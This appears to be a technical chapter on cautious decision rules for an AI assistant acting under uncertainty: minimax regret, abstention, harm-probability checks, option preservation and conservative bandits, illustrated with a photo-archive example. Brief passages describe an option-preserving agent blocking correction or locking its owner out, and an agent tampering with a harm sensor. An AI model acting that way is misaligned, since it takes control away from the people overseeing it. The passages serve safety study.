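An assistant that works overnight with nobody to consult must still choose what to do with each batch of photos, even if it chooses to leave the batch alone. If it maximises expected value, it will accept a small chance of ruin whenever the likely gain is large enough, and it relies on probabilities that may be wrong. Other decision rules give more weight to bad outcomes, and some let the assistant decline to act. This caution usually means giving up some benefit.

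### Three alternatives to expected value

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), a paper on making decisions when evidence can't settle which theory is true, describes two rules that need no probabilities. The worst-case rule takes the action whose lowest value under any hypothesis is highest. Minimax regret takes the action whose largest regret is smallest, and a system can also use it to decide when to stop asking questions. Regan and Boutilier describe minimax regret as a game against an adversary who picks the reward function that makes the system's choice look worst.

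A third rule uses the posterior but focuses on the hypotheses under which a policy does worst. In *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, Chen and Bowling draw N hypotheses at random and score a policy by its average value under the k that are worst for it. If k equals N, the score is ordinary expected value. If k is 1 and N is very large, the score is close to the policy's worst-case value, which they consider overly conservative because it ignores how likely the worst case is. When both are large, the score is the average over the worst k/N of the posterior, known in finance as conditional value at risk.

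| Choice | Worst value | Largest regret | Average over the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −200 | 200 | −95 |
| Hide reversibly | −2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask, then act | −1 | 1 | 4 |

Under the worst-case rule, the assistant leaves the photos alone. It doesn't ask about them either, because if they turn out to be keepsakes, the owner will have answered a question for nothing. An assistant that followed this rule through 50 batches would forgo 450 and learn nothing. Under minimax regret, the assistant asks if it can and otherwise hides the photos.

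Averaging over the worst fifth gives the same choices as minimax regret, since the keepsakes hypothesis makes up half of that fifth. But the result depends on how cautious the designer makes the rule. Suppose the assistant can't ask and scores each action by the worst of several sampled hypotheses. With 10 samples, hiding the photos scores 1.1 on average, so the assistant hides them. With 20, hiding scores −0.9 on average, so the assistant does nothing.

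When values are uncertain, the worst-case rule can change its recommendation if every outcome under one hypothesis becomes worse by the same amount, even though the best action under that hypothesis stays the same. Suppose every outcome is 300 worse under the clutter hypothesis, because such an owner dislikes having an archive at all. The values under clutter are then −290 for deleting, −293 for hiding and −300 for doing nothing. These are now the worst cases, and −290 is the highest of them, so the rule now favors deleting. Minimax regret is unaffected, because regrets are differences between values under the same hypothesis, and subtracting 300 from all of those values leaves the differences unchanged.

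*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) also notes that the worst-case rule depends on the overall level of costs in each scenario. In random problems with six costs between 0 and 1, the worst-case rule had an average cost of 0.343, compared with 0.329 for minimax regret. The difference is small, and these problems contained no rare disasters.

Minimax regret has its own drawback when the assistant can split its choice. A health planner who follows this rule with two treatments of uncertain benefit gives each to some of the patients. Each treatment's share is proportional to the most the planner could lose by giving everyone the other one. This limits the damage from a wrong guess. But if value is proportional to the number of photographs, an assistant that applies the rule to single photographs hides 200 in every 201 and deletes the other. This lowers the largest regret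 only from 3 to 2.985, and an owner whose photographs are keepsakes permanently loses one in 201.

None of these rules, not even the worst-case rule, protects against a hypothesis that is missing from the list.

Minimax regret can also help an agent learn the right goal. An agent sometimes learns the wrong goal because it coincided with the intended one during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an adversary selects training levels where the agent has high regret. If the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, these tend to be levels where the two goals conflict, so the agent gets more practice on them. In one game, this method taught the agent the right goal when conflicting levels made up only 1% of the original supply, too few for ordinary training to work.

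### Caution from disagreeing networks

These rules need a set of possible reward functions, and nobody can list them all for something as complicated as an image. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) instead trains 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same familiar examples, each starting from different random weights. Their predictions are similar for familiar inputs but often differ for strange ones. The agent applies Chen and Bowling's rule to these networks. In the most cautious version, it samples 20 of them and uses the one that predicts the lowest reward. The agent gets no feedback during the test, and nobody tells it which actions are cautious.

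In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for choosing the matching label and 0 for any other. An eleventh action, which the researchers think of as asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training, they showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters. When it decided about one picture at a time, the most cautious version asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters, which was 46 and 69 times as often as an ordinary agent that uses a single network. The letters that the cautious version tried to label mostly looked like digits, such as o and s. On digits, it asked for help less than 2% of the time, and all versions were at least 96.9% accurate.

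The effect was much weaker when the agent had to find one policy for a whole collection of pictures. It chose help for only 29% of the clothing and about 6% of the letters. Here, the rule selects the network with the worst average over the collection, and that network may be optimistic about many individual pictures.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, explains why the agent finds the help action. Asking for help always earns the same amount, so the networks learn to ignore the picture when predicting the reward for asking for help, and their predictions still agree when the picture is unfamiliar. Learning this takes enough data. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the digits, making the rule more cautious no longer led the agent to ask for help. With 10%, it did again, and the agent was even more cautious than with all the data.

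The other tasks had no action that was always safe:

- Correctly labelling a digit a earned a + 1, while wrongly choosing that label lost (a + 2)/9. A wrong 0 therefore lost 0.22 and a wrong 9 lost 1.22. On clothing, cautious agents chose lower numbers.
- In a variation, help earned 0.05 when a signal showed that it was available and otherwise lost 1.22. Cautious agents often asked when help was available and never when it wasn't.
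- In a driving game, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but also on it during the test. Cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed.

The driving result also shows that caution can work against the agent's goal, which was to travel as far as possible. The method has so far worked only on small problems, partly because the agent has to evaluate its policy exactly under each sampled network. It also assumes that the agent is uncertain about rewards but knows what its actions do.

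Caution based on a learned estimate can backfire if the estimate is wrong. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) tested agents that learn how widely their future rewards might vary, which is different from uncertainty due to disagreement between reward models. In the game Breakout, one agent's risk estimates identified the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing the action with the best average reward. In Seaquest, the estimates were right only 24–34% of the time in the states the agent rated riskiest, and following them in those states led to about three times as much regret as ignoring risk. The researchers found no general way to tell which games would give reliable estimates.

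### Committing or abstaining

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that sees an input in each round and can either commit, which means following an existing policy, or abstain, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

The agent needs some way to judge danger before it acts. Liaw and Plaut describe each input by n numbers and put the most familiar input at the origin, where committing is known to be beneficial. They also assume that r(x), the average reward for committing on input x, changes by at most L times the distance between inputs, so the reward can become terrible far from the origin, but only gradually. This smoothness assumption is much like the local generalisation that Plaut and colleagues use with a mentor.

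Their first theorem shows why the agent needs to be cautious. Suppose the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, as it is when an input is more than d away with probability 1/d for every d above 1. Then, under some reward function, any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. The proof takes r(x) = 1 − L × distance. The expected regret in the first round is then at least L times the average distance, minus 1, so it is infinite. Waiting a fixed number of rounds before committing doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing by abstaining.

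The second theorem shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose there are T rounds and every input is at distance T from the origin. Depending on a coin toss, committing either always earns 1 or always earns 1 − LT. The agent can't find out which without committing.

- If it ever commits, it loses at least LT − 1 in the bad case, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2.
- If it never commits, it misses T in the good case, so its expected regret is at least T/2.

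However the agent mixes committing and abstaining, its expected regret is at least the smaller of these two numbers, and both grow in proportion to T. With L equal to 1 and 1,000 rounds, they are 499.5 and 500. The regrets are almost equal, but abstaining misses a benefit, while committing risks a loss of 999 in one round. Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent should always abstain when every input is this unfamiliar.

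Between these extremes, they give an algorithm that works as follows:

1. Mark out a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T.
2. Divide it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. Abstain on every input outside the region.
4. Inside the region, commit unless the evidence shows that the current cube is harmful. This is the case when the average reward there is below zero even after adding an allowance for noise and for differences within the cube. From then on, abstain in that cube.

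The agent is therefore pessimistic about distant inputs and optimistic about nearby ones, much as Kosoy recommends. Inside the region, smoothness limits the average loss from a single commitment to about L ln T, or 14L for a million rounds. Whether this loss is tolerable depends on L, which the designer must know in advance.

Apart from constant factors, the expected regret is at most

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of inputs at least ln T away),

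where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. The first part covers learning inside the region and the second covers benefits missed outside it. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, both parts grow more slowly than T.

The bound gets much worse as each input contains more numbers. If L + σ² and the constant factors are all 1, the first part of the bound takes about 24 million rounds to fall below 1 per round with one number per input, and about 10^390 rounds with ten. The algorithm may do far better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

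Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds in which each input was a single number. A standard optimistic algorithm did well when distant inputs were rare or committing was always right, but extremely badly when distant inputs were common and harmful. The cautious algorithm did well in every case, while the regret of an agent that always abstained grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

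The cautious algorithm still missed some benefits. When inputs were often distant, about 5% of them lay outside the trusted region in the longest runs, so the agent abstained on them even when committing would have earned 1. Ten times as many rounds would reduce this share only to about 4%. The agent never tests these inputs, so it can't discover that they are safe. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in one cube could justify extending the trusted region around it.

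An assistant often does better by hiding a batch of photos than by abstaining, because it learns from the owner's reaction. Abstaining is less of a problem when the agent doesn't need its own actions to get data. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) studies a rule, learned from n cases, that can decline to choose between treatment and no treatment. Declining earns slightly more than a random guess. When declining is scored this way, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary regret in the worst case. With 10,000 cases, those factors are 0.0001 and 0.01.

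Liaw and Plaut's agent, by contrast, has to see a reward each time it commits, and an assistant often can't see one. Their model also leaves out traps, since any single loss becomes relatively small over a long enough run.

### Rejecting actions that might be harmful

A safety check can reject actions that another system proposes. Bengio and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the probability that an action will cause harm, and reject the action if the bound exceeds a set limit. They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If even the most worried member thinks the risk is below the limit, then the true risk is below it too. The check ignores members whose theories are implausible given the evidence.

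The method ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The upper bound on the probability of harm is the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis kept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, there is at least a 1 − δ probability that the bound never falls below the true probability of harm for any action.

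The proof relies on misleading evidence being rare. If the true hypothesis starts with probability p, the chance that its probability ever falls below δp is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price is 1 divided by the true hypothesis's current probability. This price never rises on average, so nobody can expect to profit from holding the share. If the price could rise by a factor of 1/δ with a probability above δ, somebody could buy at the start, sell after the rise and expect a profit.

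Suppose the evidence has reduced the probability that the photos are keepsakes from 10% to 0.4%. An assistant maximising expected value would now delete the batch without asking. With α at 0.001, the check still includes the keepsakes hypothesis, under which deletion is certain to do harm, so it rejects the deletion. The check would allow deletion only after the probability fell below 0.1%. If the photos really are keepsakes, the chance of that ever happening is at most 1%. However, owners who want the clutter gone must wait longer, because the evidence has to be about 110 times as likely under clutter as under keepsakes, compared with 22 times for the earlier limit of 0.5%.

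Bengio and colleagues tested the check on a bandit that explodes when a reward exceeds a threshold, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. Each of ten actions had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features added 1 to the reward. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps and ended if the bandit exploded. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

The results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the check rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. It rejected almost everything when α was near 0, so there were few explosions but also little reward. In between, it performed about as well as a simpler check that averaged the probability of harm over all hypotheses, though sometimes it did worse on both safety and reward. Even a check that knew the true risks allowed many explosions when C was 0.1, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives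 a 93% chance of an explosion.

The guarantee applied only to the most cautious settings. There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so α had to be below about 0.001 for any guarantee and below 0.00001 for 99% confidence. At larger values of α, the bound still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem promised, but mainly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the check usually underestimated the risk when α was large. Adding hypotheses tends to lower the true one's starting probability, so the designer then needs a smaller α, which makes the check more cautious.

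Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate which actions are safe. Another difficulty is that the theories "harm has occurred" and "a sensor has recorded harm" make the same predictions until the sensor fails. If α is small enough, the check probably keeps both theories, so it can reject tampering with the sensor if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

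*SafeCommit* (2026) adds a plan for when no action passes the test. The agent acts only if some action is safe under every hypothesis it has kept. Otherwise, it makes the most useful enquiry available and tries again. If no enquiry is useful enough, it defers, escalates the decision or abstains. In the photo example, hiding passes if "safe" means no photograph is permanently lost, so the agent can hide the batch straight away.

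### Keeping options open until the owner decides

An agent can also choose actions that leave room for correction later. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game in which the agent can't learn anything about the true reward function until the human reveals it at some random time. They compare the agent to an Uber driver between jobs, who doesn't know where the next customer will be and waits somewhere convenient for many likely customers.

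They prove that the best policy balances the average reward before the human speaks against the agent's ability to pursue many possible goals afterwards. If the human speaks with a fixed probability p at each step, the agent can treat each state s as having the reward

(1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average value of acting optimally from s,

where both averages are over the possible reward functions. It also has to discount future steps by an extra factor of 1 − p. This turns a problem that is generally very hard to solve into an ordinary Markov decision process.

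The photo archive shows how this can change a decision. Suppose that deleting keepsakes loses 20 instead of 200 and the assistant can't ask. Deleting then has an expected value of 7 and hiding 6.1, so an assistant that will never hear from the owner should delete. Now suppose the owner will later say what they want with probability p. If the assistant has hidden the photos, it can then switch to the best action, which is worth 9 on average. This raises the expected value of hiding to 6.1 + 2.9p, so the assistant should hide the photos if p is above 31%. This reason for keeping options open disappears as the expected wait grows towards infinity.

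Turner and colleagues used this theory to evaluate an existing method called attainable utility preservation. The method gives the agent a set of random extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. They tested it in two small grid worlds, where they revealed the true goal after 10 of 20 steps. A careless agent could push a crate permanently into a corner in one world and bump into a person in the other.

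For 1,000 randomly generated goals, the cautious agent did better than an ordinary one 78% of the time in the crate world but only 49% in the second world. In both worlds, it did much better when the true goal included avoiding the side effect and only slightly worse when the true goal was the exact opposite. This suggests that it kept its options open, although the researchers couldn't explain why its results with random goals differed so much between the two worlds.

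An agent that preserves its own options may take away other people's. Turner and colleagues warn that such an agent might stop people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current goal, or move so far away that they can't easily reach it. The theory rules out the agent blocking correction by assuming that its actions don't affect when the human speaks. For the photo assistant, keeping a restorable copy gives the owner more choice, but locking the owner out of the archive to prevent accidental deletions would preserve only the assistant's options.

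### When doing nothing does harm

Inaction can be dangerous, since a self-driving car can't safely do nothing in the middle of a motorway, but several of these methods treat it as safe. Liaw and Plaut define its reward as zero, and attainable utility preservation never penalises it.

Medicine has long faced a version of this problem. Researchers often compare a new treatment with the existing one and recommend keeping the existing one unless a statistical test favours the new one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that such tests conventionally allow a 5% chance of wrongly switching but a 10–20% chance of wrongly staying, with no justification based on patients' welfare. Suppose wrongly switching loses 1 unit of welfare per patient and wrongly staying loses 10. With error rates of 5% and 20%, the expected losses are 0.05 and 2. Choosing by regret accounts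 for the size of each loss, so it doesn't automatically favour the existing treatment.

Suppose the photo assistant finds a 50% chance that the archive's disk will fail overnight, a loss of 200 to the owner. It can copy everything to an online service, but there is a 10% chance that the owner considers this a serious breach of privacy, with a loss of 50. A check that rejects any action with more than a 5% chance of harm would forbid the copy. If the check also counted doing nothing as an action, it would forbid that too, leaving the assistant with no permitted choice. But doing nothing has an expected loss of 100, while copying loses at most 50, so the assistant should make the copy even if the owner is certain to object.

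## Exploring within a limit on harm

If an assistant can't ask its owner and would learn nothing by leaving the photos alone, it can still experiment as long as it keeps the possible damage small.

### Trials the owner can undo

Hiding the first batch and then following the owner's reaction is a trial of this kind, with an expected regret of 2.9. Asking is better only if the penalty for a question is less than 2.9. If the penalty were 5, perhaps because the owner was at work, the assistant should hide a batch and wait for the reaction.

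This comparison assumes that the owner reacts at once. If owners of both kinds react in only one round in five, and the assistant keeps hiding batches until they do, its expected regret rises to 2.9 × 5 = 14.5. The assistant should then accept a loss of up to 14.5 to get an answer.

An assistant can also draw the wrong conclusion from silence. Suppose owners who see clutter never react, while owners of keepsakes notice with probability 0.2 in each round. Every silent round is evidence for clutter. After nine of them, the probability of keepsakes has fallen from 10% to about 1.5%, and deleting the next batch looks slightly better than hiding it. But 13% of the owners with keepsakes would have noticed nothing by then. An assistant that required a definite reaction before deleting anything would avoid this mistake.

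### Staying where a way back exists

An agent often doesn't know which of its actions it can undo. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) starts with examples of how people handle this. A novice helicopter pilot at first flies low enough to land safely if the engine is switched off, and a skier avoids a valley that has no lift out.

Under one definition, an exploration policy is safe at level δ if, whenever somebody recalls the agent, it can get home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. At level 0.98, the agent's chance of being stranded is at most 2%.

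The agent must also have a single plan for getting back. In one of their examples, the agent is sure that a way back exists but thinks two routes are equally likely to be it, so the agent is not safe. The photo assistant would be in this position if one of two commands restored hidden photos, the other erased them, and it didn't know which was which. Planning with an average of the possible worlds is not enough either, because a route may look passable on average when it is passable in none of them.

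Finding out whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This makes the method somewhat more cautious than necessary. In their grid worlds, it overestimated the chance of getting stuck by a factor of two.

They also simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars. It could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. They scored each run by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain:

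| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned little more. A safety limit made exploration more productive here, although the rover scored best with a limit that allowed a 30% risk of losing it.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) studies an agent that doesn't know at first which actions are safe in which places. The agent assumes that safety changes smoothly from place to place, as Liaw and Plaut assume for rewards. It takes only actions that it already knows are safe and that leave it a way back. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it explores everything it can reach safely without getting stuck.

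Returning to an earlier state doesn't undo every harm. If the assistant published a family photograph and then took it down, the archive would be as it was, but strangers would have seen the picture. A designer has to include a record of who has seen the picture in the state, or the assistant will treat publication as a reversible trial.

### A budget of permitted loss

When experiments can't be undone but do only moderate harm, a designer can limit the total harm. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any point. An ordinary bandit algorithm would experiment so much at the start that it would break this limit.

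Their constraint compares the agent with a baseline, an existing policy of known, acceptable quality. If the baseline earns μ₀ per round on average and the agent's choice in round s earns μ(s), then after every round t

μ(1) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

where α is the fraction the agent may lose. The left side minus the right is the budget. Playing the baseline adds αμ₀ to it, and playing anything worth less than (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

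The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the action with the highest plausible value, as an ordinary optimistic algorithm would. It then calculates what the budget would be if that action and the algorithm's earlier experiments had their lowest plausible values. If the budget would stay at or above zero, it takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the baseline action.

With a baseline worth 0.5 and α at 10%, each baseline round adds 0.05 to the exploration budget. An untested action could be worth nothing, which would use 0.45 of the budget, so the agent plays the baseline nine times before its first experiment. Once it has enough evidence that an action is worth at least 0.45, playing that action no longer uses the budget.

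A simpler method would save up at the start until the budget covered all the losses that learning might bring. Its regret bound is about 1/(αμ₀) times that of an unconstrained learner, or 20 times with these numbers. Conservative UCB instead pays an extra amount proportional to

(number of actions) / (αμ₀),

apart from a logarithmic factor. This matters less and less over a long run, since ordinary regret keeps growing. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a cost of roughly this size in the worst case. The agent doesn't have to know the baseline's value in advance. It can estimate it along the way, with regret of the same order.

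A percentage limit needs a meaningful zero, which human values may not have. If the baseline is leaving the photos alone, which is worth 0, the budget never grows and the assistant can never risk a loss. Adding 100 to every value in the example would not change any preferences, but a 10% limit would then allow a loss of 10 per round.

### Conservative exploration from comparisons

The problem is worse when a system learns from comparisons, as in preference training, because comparisons reveal only differences in value. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows how to limit exploration in this setting. In each round, the system shows the user two items from a set, such as possible answers to a question, and observes which one the user prefers.

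Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such choices, each item x has a hidden utility f(x), and

P(user prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(f(y) − f(x))).

Two items of equal utility each win half the time, and an item whose utility is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change these probabilities.

Deb and colleagues therefore give each item a score, which is its probability of beating the best item available in that round. The best item scores 0.5, one that falls short of it by 1 scores 0.27, and one that falls short by 3 scores 0.05. If x and y are the items shown in a round and b is the baseline's choice, their constraint is that after every round

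sum of max{score(x), score(y)} ≥ (1 − α) × sum of score(b).

Only the better item of each pair counts, on the idea that a user with one good option has been served acceptably.

The older safety test comes from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which extends the budget to actions described by several features. Its algorithm, CLUCB, adds up the lowest plausible rewards of the agent's experiments and checks that the total is high enough. Deb and colleagues show that this test can fail when the evidence consists of comparisons.

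In the counterexample with α at 10%, every item is worth 0.5 plus a variable part of at most 0.225. The 0.5 cancels out of every comparison, so no amount of data can reveal it. The test must therefore allow for the possibility that an experiment is worth only its variable part, while the baseline is known to be worth at least 0.5. As a result, the test rejects so many experiments that the agent falls back on the baseline in at least 45% of rounds, however long it runs. The baseline in this example always picks the worse of the two available items, so every rejected experiment would have been safe, and regret grows in proportion to time.

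Designers could repair the test by measuring each experiment relative to the baseline, since the unknown common part then cancels out. Deb and colleagues take a different approach, which avoids absolute utilities altogether. For items whose utility is a weighted sum of their features, each round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm estimates the weights from past comparisons and sets aside any item that is clearly worse than another.
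2. From the remaining items, it proposes the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.
3. It calculates c, an upper limit on how far any remaining item falls short of the best one. The better item of the pair must then score at least 1/2 − c/4.
4. It works out the change in the budget, 1/2 − c/4 − (1 − α) × score(b). If the budget would stay at or above zero, it shows the pair.
5. Otherwise, it shows the baseline's item with one of the remaining items, and adds α × score(b) to the budget.

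If the baseline scores 0.4, α is 5% and c is 0.8, showing the proposed pair would reduce the budget by 0.08. Each fallback adds 0.02, so four fallbacks would offset that reduction, or fewer if c shrinks in the meantime.

In the last step, any pair that includes the baseline's item is safe, since only the better item counts. The algorithm can therefore choose the partner for the information it provides, and so keep learning. An ordinary conservative bandit would fall back by showing the baseline's item against itself, and the user's choice would then be random and reveal nothing. Deb and colleagues prove that the algorithm's comparison is at least half as uncertain, by their measure, as the one it would otherwise have made.

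With high probability, the constraint holds after every round, the number of fallbacks is finite, and regret over T rounds is at most about

d√T / κ + Δd² / (κ²α²s²),

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of features, Δ is the most by which the baseline can fall short of the best item, and s is the lowest score the baseline can have. κ measures how informative the least informative comparison is. The first term has the same dependence on d and T as the bound for the unconstrained method. The second is the cost of caution, which doesn't grow with time but quadruples whenever α is halved.

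The bound also depends heavily on κ. The factor 1/κ² is about 91 if utilities differ by at most 2, but about 480 million if they can differ by 10. It grows this much because users almost always reject an item that is far worse, so their choices give little information about how much worse it is. The bound is therefore least useful when some options are terrible.

Deb and colleagues also give an algorithm for utilities that aren't weighted sums, which relies on a separate program to predict users' choices. Its regret is sublinear if that program's own prediction errors grow slowly enough. They compared both algorithms with unconstrained versions in 50 simulations of 10,000 rounds each:

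| | Weighted-sum utilities | More general utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Required share of the baseline's total score | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest share, unconstrained | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds below the limit, unconstrained | about 100 | about 190 |
| Lowest share, conservative | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret of conservative version relative to unconstrained | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |

Always choosing the baseline's item was safe but led to 3.5 and 2.5 times as much regret as the conservative algorithms. The researchers tuned the algorithms beyond what the theorems cover, so the theorems don't guarantee the safety observed in these tests. The shares are averages over the 50 simulations, which could hide a violation in one of them.

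The constraint suits cases where a person looks at two answers and uses the better one. The photo assistant could satisfy it by showing the owner two mock-ups of the tidied archive. If it instead applied each option to a different batch of photos, the poor option would do real damage, and the constraint would not count that damage.

The score also barely distinguishes a very bad answer from a disastrous one. An item that falls short of the best by 5 scores 0.007, and one that falls short by 10 scores close to 0, so they use almost the same amount of the budget. With the baseline above, a round with two disastrous items uses at most 0.38, which 19 fallbacks restore.

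### When one person pays for another

A limit on the total allows gains for some people to offset harm to others. Suppose an assistant serves many owners and its baseline is to hide one batch for each, which is worth 6.1 on average. With α at 10%, each owner adds 0.61 to the budget. After 337 owners, the budget can cover the loss of 200 from deleting one person's keepsakes. The other owners are no worse off, but their contributions to the budget allow an experiment that ruins that person's archive.

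The budget can also mislead for a single person if actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the baseline may not refill the budget immediately, because earlier actions may have left the agent in a worse situation. For example, an assistant that has corrupted the archive can't recover by going back to hiding photos.

When a limit applies in every round, good results in earlier rounds don't give the agent more freedom later. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) requires each action's expected reward to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's reward in that round. Deb and colleagues leave to future work a version of this rule for comparisons.

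*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that chooses one option for each new person. Each option has a fixed value that is the same for everyone, and one safe option is always worth 0. Before trying the other options, the system knows how probable each of their possible values is. It can choose at random, but the expected value of the choice must be at least 0 for every person, given what the system knows at the time.

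The system can then try a bad-looking option only by choosing randomly between it and a good-looking one. Suppose four options have expected values of 2, 1, −1 and −2. The system may choose the first with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3, because the expected value of doing so is 0. If it instead tried the first two options in turn and both turned out to be worth less than 0, it would have no good-looking option left to balance the other two, and could never find out whether one of them was excellent.

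Bahar and colleagues show that a simple rule is best in the long run, under an assumption about how the bad-looking options compare. The system mixes any untried good-looking option with the best untried bad-looking one. Once it finds an option that is really worth more than 0, it can mix that option with each remaining one until it has tried them all.

Every person is therefore at least as well off as with the safe option, but only in expectation. The photo assistant could hide a batch with probability 0.64 and delete it with probability 0.36, because the expected gain from hiding would offset the expected loss from deleting. An owner of keepsakes would then have a 36% chance of losing them. Because the limit applies to each person's expected value in every round, nobody has to take an expected loss for the benefit of others, but people can still be harmed by bad luck or by the system's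 mistaken beliefs about them.

### Limiting the harm that actually occurs

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) places the limit on rewards the agent has received instead of expected ones. The paper recommends this for health care and investment, where people may not tolerate losses beyond the baseline, although the limit still applies to a running total.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the actual cost in each round. Their main example is a drug whose benefit and toxicity both increase with the dose. Larger doses also make the outcome less predictable, so a dose can be acceptable on average and still poison some patients. They require that toxicity stay below a threshold τ with probability at least 1 − δ for each patient. A dose satisfies this if

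g × (average toxicity at full dose + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where g is the dose's strength as a fraction of the full dose's, and κ here limits how widely toxicity can vary at full dose.

If average toxicity, κ and τ are all 0.5, a limit on expected toxicity allows the full dose. At that dose, toxicity would exceed the threshold about half the time if the variation is symmetric. With δ at 1%, the stricter limit allows only about a quarter of the full dose.

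The algorithm has to learn the average toxicity for each kind of patient. It uses optimistic estimates of the benefit and pessimistic estimates of the toxicity, then picks the best dose that meets the limit. Its regret relative to a doctor who knows everything but must obey the same limit grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. In simulations, toxicity exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13–24% for a method that limited only the expected toxicity.

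Even a 0.02% violation rate amounts to two violations in 10,000 rounds. The limit controls how often harm exceeds the threshold, but not by how much. It would treat a deletion that lost 200 and one that lost 20,000 the same if they were equally likely.

Dragazis and Pacchiano's agent can make any trial safer by reducing the dose. An assistant can't partly delete a photograph, although it could delete one photograph instead of a whole batch. The agent also has to observe the harm after each round, which an assistant often can't do.

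### Learning the limit itself

People may find it hard to state a limit on harm in numbers. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) have an agent learn the limit from people who compare pairs of recorded runs and mark each run as safe or unsafe. They found that the usual model of such comparisons, Bradley–Terry, tends to underestimate rare but severe harms.

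Suppose the limit on average cost is 5, and nine test drives have an average cost of 2 while the tenth ends in a pile-up with a cost of 100. A person who ranks the drives and marks the tenth as unsafe would give the same answers if its cost were 6. The true average is 11.8, which is over the limit, but a model that estimated the tenth drive's cost at 6 would calculate an average of 2.4, and the driving policy would pass. Such extreme costs are common in safety problems because one accident often leads to others. For instance, a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position afterwards.

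Li, Ruan and Geng add what they call a dead zone. The standard method trains the model to give unsafe runs a cost above the threshold. Their method trains the model to give those runs a cost above the threshold by a margin, which stretches the upper end of the predicted costs. They also adjust the margin during training so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share people report.

In three simulated navigation tasks, the true average costs were:

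| Task | Limit | Standard preference model | With dead zone | Agent given the true costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Push an object | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Press a button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |

The standard model also broke the limit in two of three walking and running tasks. With the dead zone, the agent earned less reward in the pushing task, 3.2 compared with 4.1 for the standard model. A dead zone that was too wide made the agent overcautious, and the right width depends on the true amounts of harm, which can't be learned from comparisons. Setting a lower limit for the standard model also reduced the harm, but gave a worse balance of safety and reward than the dead zone did.

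The method assumes that people's answers contain no errors. It limits the average harm from the agent's final policy but doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit while learning. An assistant would therefore have to learn in a simulation or from old records.

### Learning more from a small penalty

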